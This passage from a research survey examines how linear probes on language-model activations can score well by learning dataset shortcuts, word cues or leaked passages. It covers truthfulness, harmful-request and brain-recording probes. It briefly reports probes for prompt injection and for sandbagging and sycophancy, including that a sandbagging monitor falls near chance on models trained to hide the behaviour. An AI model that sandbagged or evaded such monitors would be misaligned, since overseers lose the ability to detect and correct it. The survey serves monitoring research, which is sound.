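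The test used at most 15 questions, so the difference of 8.3 percentage points amounts to little more than one question. A test this small could easily miss a moderate effect. The number of corrected answers is also an indirect measure, because a vector could change how the model reasons without correcting its answer.

Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge several of these limits. They used one model with its thinking mode off, and they describe the steering experiment as small. Most importantly, they concede that regressing out the source may remove "genuine signal alongside format information". They suggest regressing out only the number of options and the response length. That would avoid the guaranteed drop to chance, but a probe that still did well could be using vocabulary or subject matter. Response length is also a questionable format feature, since different types of reasoning may take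 different numbers of words.

Papers that cite the work can omit these caveats. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues, 2026) cites it as having shown that format variables account for a probe's accuracy. The cited work shows that a perfect score is no evidence of separate reasoning types when each type has its own dataset, but it leaves open whether the model also represents the types.

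### Testing on datasets that the probe has never seen

Researchers can leave an entire source out of training and test the probe on it, instead of trying to remove the source from the activations. Cues that identify the other sources should then help little. This can't work when each label has only one source. If researchers hold out αNLI, the training data contains no abductive questions, so the probe can't learn to predict that label. *Beyond Row-Level Prediction* (2026) encounters the same problem with representations of data tables, where holding out whole tables is a sensible test when several tables share a label but makes no sense when the task is to recognise the table itself.

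Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, used this method on probes that detect malicious prompts, such as requests for harmful information or instructions hidden in an email to hijack an AI assistant. The data came from 18 datasets with about 105,000 prompts. Fomin merged two similar datasets, leaving six that were entirely malicious, five that were entirely harmless and six that were mixed. The table compares the AUROC from ordinary cross-validation, which puts prompts from every dataset in both training and test sets, with the AUROC when each dataset in turn is absent from training:

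| Model | Ordinary cross-validation | Whole dataset held out |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 |

The original scores leave almost no room for improvement and hide large differences between the models. The drop in accuracy also varies a lot between datasets. Llama's accuracy fell from 94.5% to 69.1% on one mixed dataset but only from 97.9% to 96.7% on another.

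Testing whether a classifier can predict the source dataset is informative here, unlike in the reasoning study, because several datasets share each label. A probe could in principle separate malicious from harmless prompts without being able to tell the datasets apart. A linear classifier identified the dataset from Llama's activations 89.1% of the time, so the malicious-prompt probe could have used the source dataset as a shortcut, but this result does not show how much it relied on it.

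Shortcuts are probably not the whole reason for the drop. A held-out dataset may contain a kind of attack that the training datasets lack, and a probe could fail on it because it had no examples to learn from. Fomin also pooled the scores of probes trained on different data, which can lower the AUROC if one probe tends to give higher scores than another. When Fomin removed 14 features that seemed to depend on particular datasets, the pooled AUROC barely changed, and he does not claim that such shortcuts caused the drop.

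Removing information about the source did not solve the problem either. Fomin deleted the 16 directions in Llama's activations that best predicted the dataset. Average accuracy on held-out datasets fell by 1.75 percentage points, whereas deleting 16 random directions made almost no difference. Accuracy rose by 21.4 points on one held-out dataset and fell by 34.4 on another. This suggests that some directions carry information about both a prompt's source and whether it is malicious, so deleting them removes some of each. Six other standard remedies also failed to close the gap.

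Testing a probe on a held-out source reveals a shortcut but does not prevent the probe from learning it. *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora* (2026) makes this point about probes that grade the writing of language learners. Exam questions often set a different topic for each level, so a probe can learn to recognise topics instead of ability. Its score drops on a new collection of essays, but recognising topics still improves its score on the training data.

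### A design that could settle the question

Probes for types of reasoning first need several benchmarks per type, preferably written by different people in different ways. Fomin notes that if the datasets share a method of construction, holding one out will understate how badly the probe does elsewhere. Adding more questions from the same three benchmarks would not help. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (Noël, 2026) reports a similar result for probes that measure whether a model recognises that it is being tested. On a scale from 0 to 1, the reliability of comparisons between models would rise to only 0.021 with unlimited test items, but to 0.541 with unlimited prompt wordings.

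The number of benchmarks also limits what a significance test can show. Sahoo and colleagues shuffled the labels 5,000 times and found $p < 0.0002$, but this shows only that the three datasets differ. To test for something that benchmarks of the same type have in common, the researcher should keep each benchmark intact and shuffle which ones belong together. With $m$ benchmarks for each of three types, the number of distinct groupings is

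$$\frac{(3m)!}{(m!)^3 \cdot 3!}$$

This gives 1 grouping with one benchmark per type, 15 with two, 280 with three and 5,775 with four. The smallest possible p-value is 1 divided by the number of groupings, so it can't fall below the usual threshold of 0.05 with two benchmarks per type, but can be as low as about 0.004 with three.

A precise estimate of accuracy needs more than three held-out benchmarks. *Latent Undertow* (2026) applies Fomin's test to 29 datasets and reports that accuracy has a standard deviation of at least 25 percentage points across held-out datasets, compared with about 1 point across the folds of an ordinary cross-validation. If accuracy varied as much across reasoning benchmarks, an average over three held-out benchmarks would have a standard error of about 14 points, and reducing it to 5 would take about 25 benchmarks.

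The second requirement, which Sahoo and colleagues propose as a remedy, is that all types of reasoning have the same format, number of options and range of vocabulary. Otherwise, if every abductive benchmark offered two options, a probe could succeed on new benchmarks by counting them. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* takes a similar approach to the question that Noël studied, using a two-by-two dataset that partly separates a prompt's purpose from its format. Its probes mostly responded to the structured format typical of benchmarks and did not generalise across free-form prompts. Building in this balance from the start is better than discarding questions until the groups match, because Snoek and colleagues found that discarding examples tends to remove those that are hard to classify, which inflates the score.

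With four benchmarks per type, the researcher could then train the probe on three of each type and test it on the remaining one of each, repeating this for all 64 combinations. Accuracy well above one third, and above that of nearly all the shuffled groupings, would show that the activations carry something that benchmarks of the same type share. Because the probe reads the prompt before the model has begun its answer, the activations may encode only the type of problem, and not a difference in how the model reasons. If accuracy were near one third on the held-out benchmarks but 100% on new questions from the training benchmarks, this would show that the probe had learned to identify the datasets. A weaker signal for reasoning might still exist, and training on more benchmarks per type would make the probe more likely to find it.

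## Truthfulness and harmful-request probes that may have learned wording

Using several benchmarks per label makes it harder for a probe to succeed by detecting which benchmark a text came from. But wording can still reveal the label within a single dataset, as "not" did in the earlier example of altered encyclopedia statements. Researchers can look for such cues without running a language model.

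### Surface cues in truthfulness benchmarks

Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026), in *Judging by the Cover*, audited 14 benchmarks in this way. They described each answer by six numbers: whether it starts with a negation, how many negation words it contains, what share of its words are hedges such as "probably", how many words it has, how long they are on average, and how varied they are. A logistic regression then predicted the label from these numbers alone, without the question or any model's activations. Some of the results were:

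| Benchmark | What it tests | AUROC from six surface features |
|---|---|---|
| HaluEval QA | Telling correct answers from invented ones | 0.973 |
| MedHallu | The same, for medical questions | 0.821 |
| TruthfulQA | Rejecting common misconceptions | 0.715 |
| MultiNLI | Whether one sentence follows from another | 0.641 |
| BoolQ | Yes-or-no questions | 0.525 |
| PIQA | Everyday physical common sense | 0.509 |

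HaluEval's problem is mostly answer length, since its invented answers average 11.2 words and its correct ones average 2.3. Another benchmark, HaluBench, includes 10,000 examples copied from HaluEval with their labels, and the six features have an AUROC of 0.971 on those examples.

TruthfulQA is a standard dataset for truthfulness probes. The version that Namjoo and colleagues used has 790 questions, each with one correct and one incorrect answer. Negation is the main cue to which answer is correct, and removing the two negation features lowers the AUROC from 0.715 to 0.592. "No" appears in 195 correct answers and 49 incorrect ones, and "nothing" appears in 61 correct answers and no incorrect ones. This is because the questions are about misconceptions, so "nothing happens" is often the right answer. But a probe that learned to associate negation with truth would be useless on ordinary statements.

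To reduce the problem, Namjoo and colleagues developed a procedure called Audit-Prune, which removes the pairs of answers that contribute most to the pattern. Let $\Delta z_{i,f}$ be the difference between the correct and incorrect answers of pair $i$ on feature $f$, in standard deviations, and let $\overline{\Delta z}_f$ be the difference between the averages for all correct and all incorrect answers. If $\beta_f$ is the feature's weight in the logistic regression, the pair's score is

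$$b_i = \sum_{f=1}^{6} |\beta_f|\,|\Delta z_{i,f}|\;\mathbf{1}\{\Delta z_{i,f}\,\overline{\Delta z}_f > 0\}$$

The last factor is 1 if the pair differs in the same direction as the dataset as a whole, and 0 otherwise. A correct answer with three negations, paired with an incorrect one that has none, therefore gets a high score. The procedure removes the highest-scoring pair, refits the regression, and repeats this until the AUROC is no higher than a chosen limit. It then puts back any removed pairs that don't push the AUROC above the limit.

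With a limit of 0.53, 476 of the 790 pairs remained, and the audit's AUROC on them was 0.528. The procedure kept removing pairs until this score was low enough, so the score is not independent evidence that the dataset is clean. Namjoo and colleagues acknowledge that other features may still separate the answers. The pruning also changed the mix of topics, leaving 1 of 10 pairs about politics and 3 of 16 about nutrition, but all 11 about confusions of location.

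### Whether a probe uses the cues

The audit shows that a probe could have used these cues, but not that any particular probe did. A probe that detects negation and a probe that detects truth can both do well on TruthfulQA, and its audit score is 0.715 either way. Comparing a probe's AUROC with the audit score doesn't help much, because if the probe reaches 0.95, the part above 0.715 could come from knowledge of the facts or from cues that the six features miss. PIQA's low audit score rules out only a simple use of these six features.

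A better test reverses the cues and checks whether the probe's answers change. Namjoo and colleagues had a language model write 131 pairs of answers about misconceptions, in which the incorrect answer was longer, hedged and full of negation, and the correct one was a short, positive statement. They also had it write 131 pairs on neutral topics, with no instructions to favour or avoid these cues. They trained linear classifiers on TruthfulQA, using each model's final-layer activations averaged over the answer. The table shows how often the classifier scored the correct answer in a pair above the incorrect one. Guessing would give 50%.

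| Activations from | Natural wording | Cues reversed | Cues reversed, after training on the 476 cleaned pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 63% | 27% | 45% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 61% | 44% | 58% |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 64% | 43% | 63% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 68% | 47% | 52% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 61% | 59% | 57% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 66% | 59% | 63% |
| None (six surface features) | 60% | 0% | 0% |

The Llama result is strong evidence that the classifier used the cues. Its accuracy on the reversed pairs was 27%, about five standard errors below 50%. If those pairs were only harder, accuracy would move towards 50%. Training on 476 randomly chosen pairs gave 24%, so the improvement to 45% wasn't due to the smaller training set. The evidence is weaker for the other models, and the Qwen2.5-1.5B classifier barely changed.

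The reversed answers are also strange. One example in the instructions for writing them begins "Never do ostriches resist burying their heads", which a reader has to untangle before judging. An automated check flagged possible changes to the claim in 40 of the 111 pairs restyled with the final instructions. Namjoo and colleagues kept these pairs after checking their truth labels by hand.

Another way to find out what a probe has learned is to run it on unrelated text. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues did this in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) for one of their 113 probing datasets, where the task was to tell ChatGPT's writing from people's. They used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations down into many features that are each active on only a few inputs. A single feature had an AUROC of 0.82 on the task, but on unrelated text it responded mainly to full stops and other punctuation.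 It had scored well because the probes read the last token, and the AI-written texts tended to end in a full stop and the human ones in a space.

Kantamneni and colleagues then ran an ordinary logistic regression probe on 2.8 million tokens of general text, and it too responded most strongly to punctuation. The probe had therefore learned a cue that was in its dataset. The researchers also noticed that a feature for strings of numbers had an AUROC of 0.78 at identifying headlines from the Obama administration, but didn't establish why. They checked only two of the 113 datasets in detail for quality problems, so it is unknown how many of the others have similar cues.

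### Rewording the test

Testing a probe on paraphrases is easier than reversing specific cues, but the results are harder to interpret. *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026) reports an extreme case: an honesty direction trained on TruthfulQA questions had an AUROC of at least 0.9997 on the original wording in all five models. On reworded versions of 106 held-out questions, the AUROC was between 0.52 and 0.59, even when the rewording only replaced individual words. The paper concludes that the direction depends heavily on how the training questions were phrased.

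Such drops may also occur because the model itself represents truth less clearly when the wording is unusual. Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, tested this by adding typos to statements, rearranging their clauses or translating them into French and Spanish. They trained new probes on each altered version, so a mismatch between the training and test wording could not explain poor results. For Llama 3.1 8B, the AUROC on simple true and false statements started at 0.96 or higher and fell as the text became less predictable to the model.

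If the original probe fails on paraphrases but a newly trained one succeeds, the original probably relied on wording. If both fail, the model may no longer distinguish true statements from false ones, but typos could also have removed a word cue that helped the original probe.

### Probes for harmful requests

Wording is an even more obvious risk for probes that detect harmful requests, since words such as "bomb" are common in harmful requests and rare in harmless ones. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers on the last token's activation in models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families. The harmless training examples came from Alpaca, a set of everyday instructions, and the harmful ones from either BeaverTails or ForbiddenQuestions. The classifiers were more than 98% accurate on new examples from the training datasets. The researchers then tested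 them on three datasets not used in training.

| Model | Harmful training data | Familiar data | Dolly (all harmless) | HarmBench (all harmful) | AdvBench (all harmful) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | BeaverTails | 99.5% | 86.0% | 29.0% | 41.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | ForbiddenQuestions | 99.4% | 94.2% | 7.5% | 15.2% |
| Gemma-3-27B | BeaverTails | 100.0% | 79.2% | 16.5% | 21.7% |
| Gemma-3-27B | ForbiddenQuestions | 99.4% | 89.8% | 0.0% | 1.2% |

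Changing the layer made little difference. With BeaverTails as the harmful training data, Wang and colleagues compared the first, middle and last layers of three models. Accuracy on familiar data was 94% to 98% at the first layer and above 99% at the other two, but accuracy on AdvBench was between 23% and 46% at every layer. The high score at the first layer suggests that the probes can classify familiar data largely from individual words, because the model has hardly begun to combine them at that point.

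These numbers look worse than Fomin's AUROC of 0.912 for the same Llama model on held-out datasets, but the two results are compatible. Each new dataset here contains only one class, so its accuracy is a hit rate or a correct-rejection rate at one fixed threshold. If a probe flags a share $t$ of harmful requests and a share $f$ of harmless ones, its AUROC can be anywhere in the range

$$t(1-f) \;\le\; \text{AUROC} \;\le\; 1 - f(1-t)$$

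For the first row of the table, $t$ is 0.417 on AdvBench and $f$ is 0.14 on Dolly, so the AUROC is between 0.36 and 0.92. The probe might rank requests fairly well and just need a lower threshold. But a poorly chosen threshold can't fully explain the results for the Gemma probe trained on ForbiddenQuestions, which flagged about 10% of Dolly's harmless requests and none of HarmBench's harmful ones. Those harmless requests scored higher than every harmful one, and changing the threshold doesn't change that order.

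*Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (2026) is much more optimistic. It reports a stable linear direction for harmful intent in 12 models and on three held-out benchmarks, using only 100 training examples per class. It also warns against relying on AUROC, citing a safety classifier with an AUROC of 0.94 that caught only 30% of harmful requests at a 1% false-positive rate. The direction's success on held-out benchmarks doesn't rule out word cues, because different collections of harmful requests may share alarming vocabulary.

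### Testing words and sentence patterns separately

Wang and colleagues ran three further experiments to find out what their probes had learned. They first trained a naive Bayes classifier, which only counts words and short phrases. It was 84% to 100% accurate on familiar data, and usually above 95%. As in the truthfulness audit, this shows that word cues were enough for high accuracy, but not that the probes relied on them.

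In their second experiment, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of each request with something harmless but keep its structure. For example, "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". A probe that detected harm should have classified these requests as harmless, but the probes did so only 8% to 37% of the time. When GPT-4o also paraphrased the harmless versions, accuracy rose to between 83% and 100%. Wang and colleagues concluded that the probes depended on "instructional patterns", such as the way a request is phrased.

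The probes' failure on the harmless versions is convincing evidence against them, but their recovery on paraphrases is less informative. Paraphrasing might lead the probes to classify any request as harmless, especially since another OpenAI model wrote most of the Alpaca instructions used as harmless training examples. Paraphrasing the original harmful requests would test this, but Wang and colleagues don't report doing so. If the probes classified those as harmless too, their high accuracy on the harmless paraphrases would only reflect a bias towards that answer.

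Their last experiment used harmless questions that contain alarming words, such as how to kill a Python process. The probes flagged 40% to 80% of these questions as harmful. Replacing the alarming words didn't stop the false positives, and putting alarming words in harmless questions caused more, so the probes seem to have responded to both vocabulary and sentence patterns.

The models themselves seem able to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. When Wang and colleagues asked three of them directly whether requests were safe, they were right at least 96.5% of the time on two harmful and two harmless datasets. Asking the question changes the activations, so this doesn't prove that the same information was available to the probes. But it suggests that the training data led the probes to learn an easier cue, not that the models can't recognise harm.

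### What happens after removing the words

Deleting the most predictive words tests a probe's dependence on them more directly. *The Illusion of Intent*, a 2026 ICML workshop paper, did this with probes for malicious intent, and their AUROC fell from 1.0 to below 0.10.

A probe that only counted the deleted words would give every request the same score after the deletion, for an AUROC of 0.5. An AUROC below 0.10 means that the probe now usually ranks harmless requests above malicious ones, so reversing its scores would give an AUROC above 0.90. The edited malicious and harmless requests must still differ in some way that the probe responds to, but it scores that difference in the wrong direction.

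A simple example shows how this can happen. Suppose a probe adds 10 points for each alarming word and subtracts 1 for every word in the request:

| Request | Alarming words | Total words | Score | Score after deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 2 | 12 | 20 − 12 = 8 | 0 − 10 = −10 |
| Harmless | 0 | 8 | 0 − 8 = −8 | 0 − 8 = −8 |

The length penalty does not affect the ranking of the original requests, because the alarming words outweigh it. Once those words are deleted, length determines the ranking and the malicious request comes last. If all the requests resembled these two, the AUROC would fall from 1 to 0. The real probe's second cue may be something other than length, even a side effect of the deletion such as broken grammar. The result is good evidence that the original score depended on the deleted words, but it does little to show that the probe detected nothing else.

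Deleting words can also remove legitimate evidence. The word "bomb" is often a good reason to suspect a request, and a monitor that ignored it completely would be worse. A cue counts as a leak only if it would be missing, or no longer tied to the label, when the probe is in use.

That condition clearly fails in some tests of probes for hidden behaviour. *Linear probes rely on textual evidence*, also presented at ICML in 2026, studied sandbagging, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and bias. The text given to the probe sometimes revealed the behaviour, for example through a system prompt or the model's written reasoning. Filtering out this evidence lowered the AUROC by 8 to 38 percentage points, depending on the setting. On models trained for the study to behave in these ways without mentioning it, the AUROC was 0.51 instead of 0.89 for sandbagging, and 0.58 instead of 0.74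 for bias.

A probe for sandbagging is most useful when the model doesn't reveal that it is sandbagging, so 0.51 is the more relevant figure. The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, since the extra training could have changed how the models represent the behaviour. But filtering the text of the original examples also lowered the scores, which supports the same interpretation.

### When probes beat text-only classifiers

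Comparison with a text-only baseline can also support a probe. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) compared probes with a logistic regression on weighted counts of words and word pairs. The regression had an AUROC of 0.90 to 0.98 on toxicity and jailbreak data, leaving little room for a probe on activations to do better. On sentiment, its AUROC was only 0.83, compared with 0.97 for a probe on activations. This makes sense because sentiment depends more on how words combine, as in "not bad".

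The baseline needs a fair amount of training data. In the same paper, the word-count classifier's AUROC for toxicity was 0.836 with 500 labelled examples and 0.904 with about 5,000. A baseline trained on very little text could therefore make the activations look more valuable than they are.

Ordinary test sets aren't ideal for this comparison because their word cues usually point to the right answer. In *Structured but Silent*, Choo, Song and colleagues (2026) wrote 220 queries whose wording suggests the wrong answer. They wanted to know whether a model's activations show three things about a request: whether it needs outside information, whether it needs calculation or other processing, and whether it changes anything in the world, such as a booking. One misleading query mentions a report called "Current Stock", which sounds like a request for live data, but the query itself states the number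 of cables the user asks about.

Choo and colleagues trained probes and text-only classifiers on the same 1,600 ordinary queries. The table shows how often each method got all three answers right. Guessing would do so 12.5% of the time. The probe ranges cover four models.

| Method | Ordinary queries | Misleading queries |
|---|---|---|
| Probes on activations | 92.5–94.8% | 58.2–62.3% |
| Counts of words and word pairs | 83.3% | 38.6% |
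| Word and character sequences | 86.0% | 35.9% |
| Sentence embeddings (E5) | 84.1% | 37.3% |

The probes' lead over the baselines more than doubled on the misleading queries, so the probes must use some information that these baselines miss. The lead isn't just an advantage over counting words, because the baselines include sentence embeddings, which come from a neural network that processes whole sentences. But the probes still lost about a third of their accuracy, which suggests that misleading words affected them too.

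Two details of the design probably helped the probes. First, another language model had to label each misleading query without being shown the intended answer, and only queries that passed its checks entered the test. This favours queries that language models tend to interpret correctly. Second, the third question is partly about wording by definition, because its label depends on the literal verb. A request to "find a hotel" counts as changing nothing, even if the user wants to book one. Llama's probe scored 97.3% on the misleading queries aimed at this question, but only 72.7% and 67.1% on those aimed at the other two.

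*Regime-Conditional Verification* (2026) responds directly to Wang and colleagues. Its probes use the activations of safety classifiers to predict when the classifiers are wrong. In six combinations of classifier and dataset, the probes caught 29% to 81% of the unsafe items that the classifier had missed. A text-only control trained on the same examples caught 7% to 56%, at least 21.6 percentage points less than the probes in every combination. The control used a default penalty on large weights instead of a tuned one, which may have lowered its results slightly. The paper also points out that predicting a classifier's mistakes is a different task from detecting harmful requests, so its findings don't refute the earlier result.

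If a probe beats a text-only classifier, that rules out only the cues the classifier can use. The probe's advantage could come from the meaning of a request, but it could also come from word order, tone or some other cue that happens to match the labels.

### Building pairs that hide the label

Instead of looking for cues afterwards, researchers can try to keep them out of the dataset. Abdelwahab, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *What are They Thinking?*, built matched pairs for four concepts: ambition, investigation, democracy and envy. Their method has four main steps:

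1. Take one to three consecutive sentences from old books as a template. The template has nothing to do with the concept.
2. Ask a language model to write one example with the concept and one without it, both following the template's sentence structure.
3. Have a separately prompted model label every example from a definition of the concept, after checking this labeller against at least 360 human labels.
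4. Keep only the pairs in which the two examples get opposite labels.

In one pair, Jake confidently announces that he aims to reach a million followers, while Sarah says with certainty that she needs her followers to see something. Both sentences give a quotation, then the speaker and the manner of speaking, so sentence structure shouldn't reveal which one shows ambition.

An example's vocabulary can still reveal its label. Abdelwahab and colleagues averaged the vectors of each example's tokens before the first layer, when no token's vector contains information about the other tokens, so the average is essentially a weighted word count. A probe on this average identified ambition in Llama-3-8B with 87% accuracy, compared with about 92% for a probe on the last token's activation at the final layer. Most of the result was therefore available from the words alone. A probe on the last token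 before the first layer was close to guessing, but this shows only that the final token doesn't reveal the label.

They argue from a second experiment that the model's activations capture more than word counts. In 32-sentence stories where only two sentences showed ambition, the score from the last token rose and fell at the right places, while the score from a running average barely moved. But the running average includes the whole story so far, so two sentences have little effect on it. A fairer test would compare the probe with a count of ambitious words in just the latest sentence, which would also rise and fall.

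Abdelwahab and colleagues acknowledge that they did not systematically check whether the examples followed their templates, and that subtler patterns could still reveal the label. The test examples came from the same generator as the training examples, so they would share any such patterns.

*The Illusion of Intent* uses stricter pairs, in which the malicious and harmless requests share their vocabulary and differ only in intent. Standard probes did poorly on these pairs, but in a preliminary pilot, training on such pairs made probes considerably more robust to them. For some concepts, it may be impossible to match the vocabulary without making the examples unnatural. People often express ambition by saying they aim for something, so a dataset without such phrases would leave out many ordinary examples of ambition. Researchers could instead include these phrases as often in examples without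 ambition, such as "I aim to be home by six", as in examples with it.

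## Training and test sets that share passages or positions

A dataset with well-matched wording can still give a misleading score if closely related examples end up in both the training and test sets. The best-documented case of this leak comes from neuroscience, where researchers use language-model activations to predict recordings of human brain activity.

### Predicting brain recordings from activations

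Researchers record brain activity while people read or listen to a text, and run the same text through a language model. They then fit a linear regression that predicts each brain measurement from the model's activations, and test it on held-out parts of the text. This regression is a linear probe whose label is a brain signal. Many researchers have taken accurate predictions, or a high "brain score", as a sign that the model and the brain process language in similar ways.

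In *The Neural Architecture of Language* (2021), Schrimpf and colleagues compared how well 43 language models predicted brain responses in three datasets. GPT2-XL, the largest version of GPT-2, did best, and on one dataset it accounted for all the variation that wasn't noise. Models that were better at predicting the next word also tended to predict brain responses better, and even untrained models with random weights did surprisingly well. The researchers concluded that prediction shapes how the brain understands language, and that the transformer design may itself make a model more brain-like.

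Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues (2024), in *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?*, reanalysed the same three datasets:

| Dataset | Task | Recording | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pereira (two experiments) | Reading short passages | Functional MRI, one scan per sentence | 627 sentences in 168 passages |
| Fedorenko | Reading unconnected sentences | Electrodes on the brain, one value per word | 416 words in 52 sentences |
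| Blank | Listening to stories | Functional MRI, one scan every 2 seconds | 1,317 scans in 8 stories |

### Why a random split fails

Schrimpf and colleagues split the data at random, so sentences 1 and 3 of a passage could be in the training set and sentence 2 in the test set. Brain recordings made close together in time are similar, partly for reasons unrelated to the text. A regression can therefore predict the recording for sentence 2 from those for sentences 1 and 3, as long as the activations indicate that the three sentences come from the same passage.

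To find out how much this matters, Feghhi and colleagues built a model that contains no language at all, only closeness in time. It gives each item $i$ one feature for every item $j$ in the dataset. Up to scaling,

$$f_{ij} = \begin{cases} e^{-(i-j)^2/2\sigma^2} & \text{if } i \text{ and } j \text{ are in the same passage} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

With $\sigma = 1$, the second sentence of a four-sentence passage has the features 0.61, 1, 0.61 and 0.14, and zeros for every other passage. If only this sentence is in the test set, its features overlap with those of its neighbours in the training set, so the regression predicts something close to their recordings. If the whole passage is in the test set, every training example has zeros in those four places, so the regression learns nothing about them and predicts the average recording.

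Under random splits, this model scored higher than GPT2-XL in both Pereira experiments. Feghhi and colleagues then asked how much of GPT2-XL's success it could account for. Let $R^2$ be the share of variation in the test recordings that a regression explains. The overlap is

$$\Omega = 1 - \frac{R^2_{\text{both}} - R^2_{\text{closeness}}}{R^2_{\text{GPT2-XL}}}$$

For example, if closeness explained 10% of the variation, GPT2-XL 8% and the two together 11.5%, then closeness would account for all but 1.5 of GPT2-XL's 8 points, and $\Omega$ would be 81%. The actual values of $\Omega$ were 81.5% and 62.7% for the two Pereira experiments and 56.8% for Fedorenko. On Blank, the closeness model's $R^2$ was more than 100 times GPT2-XL's, and when Feghhi and colleagues held out whole stories instead, GPT2-XL did no better than chance there.

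The random split also changed which layers looked most brain-like. In the Pereira data, GPT2-XL's early and late layers scored best under random splits, but its middle layers scored best when whole passages were held out. The correlation between the two sets of layer scores was −0.93 in one experiment and −0.76 in the other. Random splits inflated some layers' scores more than others, so lowering every score by the same amount would still have left the wrong layers ranked highest.

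However, sentences from one passage share a topic as well as being close in time, so some of what the closeness model predicts may be a response to language rather than an artifact of timing. These datasets can't separate the two.

### Sentence length and position

Holding out whole passages does not remove cues that recur in every passage. Feghhi and colleagues found that two such cues, a sentence's length and its position in the passage, together accounted for 98.4% of what the untrained GPT2-XL explained in one Pereira experiment and 100% in the other.

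An untrained model's activations can encode both a sentence's position and its length, but neither effect suggests that the transformer design is brain-like. GPT-2's position vectors make the activations for sentences at the same position similar, even when the vectors are random. Feghhi and colleagues represented each sentence by the sum of its tokens' activations. The first feed-forward layer shifts the average of each token's activation slightly above zero, so longer sentences have larger sums.

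For the trained model, they added simple features one group at a time and measured how much of GPT2-XL's explained variation these covered:

| Features | Pereira, experiment 1 | Pereira, experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence length and position | 39% | 61% |
| + one fixed vector per word | 81% | 90% |
| + word senses (such as "mouse" the animal or the device) | 86% | 93% |
| + sentence structure | 90% | 98% |

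These shares may be somewhat too high. GPT2-XL has 1,600 features per layer, and the larger experiment has only 384 sentences, so a regression on GPT2-XL is more likely to overfit than one on a few simple features. Position may also be a proxy for something linguistic. In the Fedorenko data, activity at many electrodes rises through a sentence, and earlier work linked that rise to the reader building up the sentence's meaning.

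### Where the dispute stands

The same group extended the analysis to 45 models in *Spurious alignment between large language models and brains* (Hadidi, Feghhi and colleagues, 2026, *Nature Communications*). When they held out whole passages, sentences or stories, GPT2-XL's score fell but stayed above the closeness model's score of zero. The link between next-word prediction and brain scores largely disappeared, and was significant only if the comparison included two simple models, which give each word a fixed vector and did badly at both tasks.

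Hadidi and colleagues identified eight studies that used random splits, only one of which clearly said so. Seven of the eight used the datasets above. Of 28 studies on other datasets, only one split its data at random. Hadidi and colleagues stress that their results do not imply that the whole field has failed. Studies with longer stories and more data often still find that better next-word predictors have higher brain scores.

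The Pereira data have three or four passages on each topic. Hadidi and colleagues held out at most one passage per topic at a time, so the training set always had others on the same topic. One argument for random splits, that they let the training set cover more topics, therefore doesn't apply to these data.

In *From Language to Cognition* (2025), AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues, including Schrimpf, compared random and passage-based splits of the Pereira data and described the version without shared context as the most stringent. They found that brain scores follow next-word prediction early in a model's training but not later. They still attribute the scores of untrained models to how those models combine words in context, since attention with position information worked best. Feghhi and colleagues' explanation predicts the same result, because they think the brain scores depend on position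 information.

Other recent work also holds out continuous stretches of data. *When Language Models Lose Their Mind* (2026), for example, tests on whole scanning runs. Researchers still disagree about what a good score on new text means. *Cross-lingual brain-language model alignment is robust but challenges hierarchical and computational accounts* (2026) reports that models predict brain activity in Mandarin, English and French speakers, but concludes that this reveals less about shared computation than people had thought.

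*Do Language Models Align with Brains?* (Jia, 2026) reports a more negative result. Jia required activations to beat a simple baseline and the best of several controls, including random features with the same similarity over time and real activations shifted to the wrong moments. None of 414 comparisons on three other datasets passed. But only 35 of them had a positive correlation with the recordings, so the results are weak evidence against studies in which models predict well.

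### Splitting by token in ordinary probes

The same mistake is easy to make with an activation cache, because the cache is a long list of vectors and standard software will shuffle it. Suppose a researcher caches activations for 100 news articles of 200 tokens each, labels each article as satire or not, and puts a random 80% of the 20,000 vectors in the training set. For each test token, an average of 159 of the other 199 tokens from its article are in the training set. The chance that the training set includes at least one of a typical test token's two neighbours is $1 - 0.2^2 = 96\%$. Neighbouring tokens have nearly the same text before them, so their activations can be very similar.

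To see how much this could inflate a score, suppose that a coin toss decides each article's label, $y_d = \pm 1$. Write a token's activation as $h = \mu_d + \varepsilon$. Here $\mu_d$ is a component of length $m$ that all tokens in article $d$ share, and $\varepsilon$ is random variation with standard deviation $\sigma$ in every direction. If the components of the $D$ articles are at right angles to one another, a probe can use the weights

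$$w = \frac{1}{m^2}\sum_{d=1}^{D} y_d\,\mu_d, \qquad w \cdot h = y_d + w \cdot \varepsilon, \qquad \text{accuracy} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{m}{\sigma\sqrt{D}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is again the cumulative normal distribution. With 100 articles, this gives:

| Length of the shared component | Accuracy on other tokens from the same articles | Accuracy on new articles |
|---|---|---|
| $5\sigma$ | 69% | 50% |
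| $10\sigma$ | 84% | 50% |
| $20\sigma$ | 98% | 50% |

In a model with 768-dimensional activations, the random part has a typical length of about $28\sigma$. The shared component can therefore be smaller than the variation between tokens and still let a probe "predict" coin tosses with 98% accuracy. The leak would weaken with more articles but not with more tokens per article.

Sharing passages between training and test sets is mainly a danger when the label applies to the whole document. If the label changes from token to token, as parts of speech do, identifying the document helps much less in predicting it.

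### Predicting how much text remains

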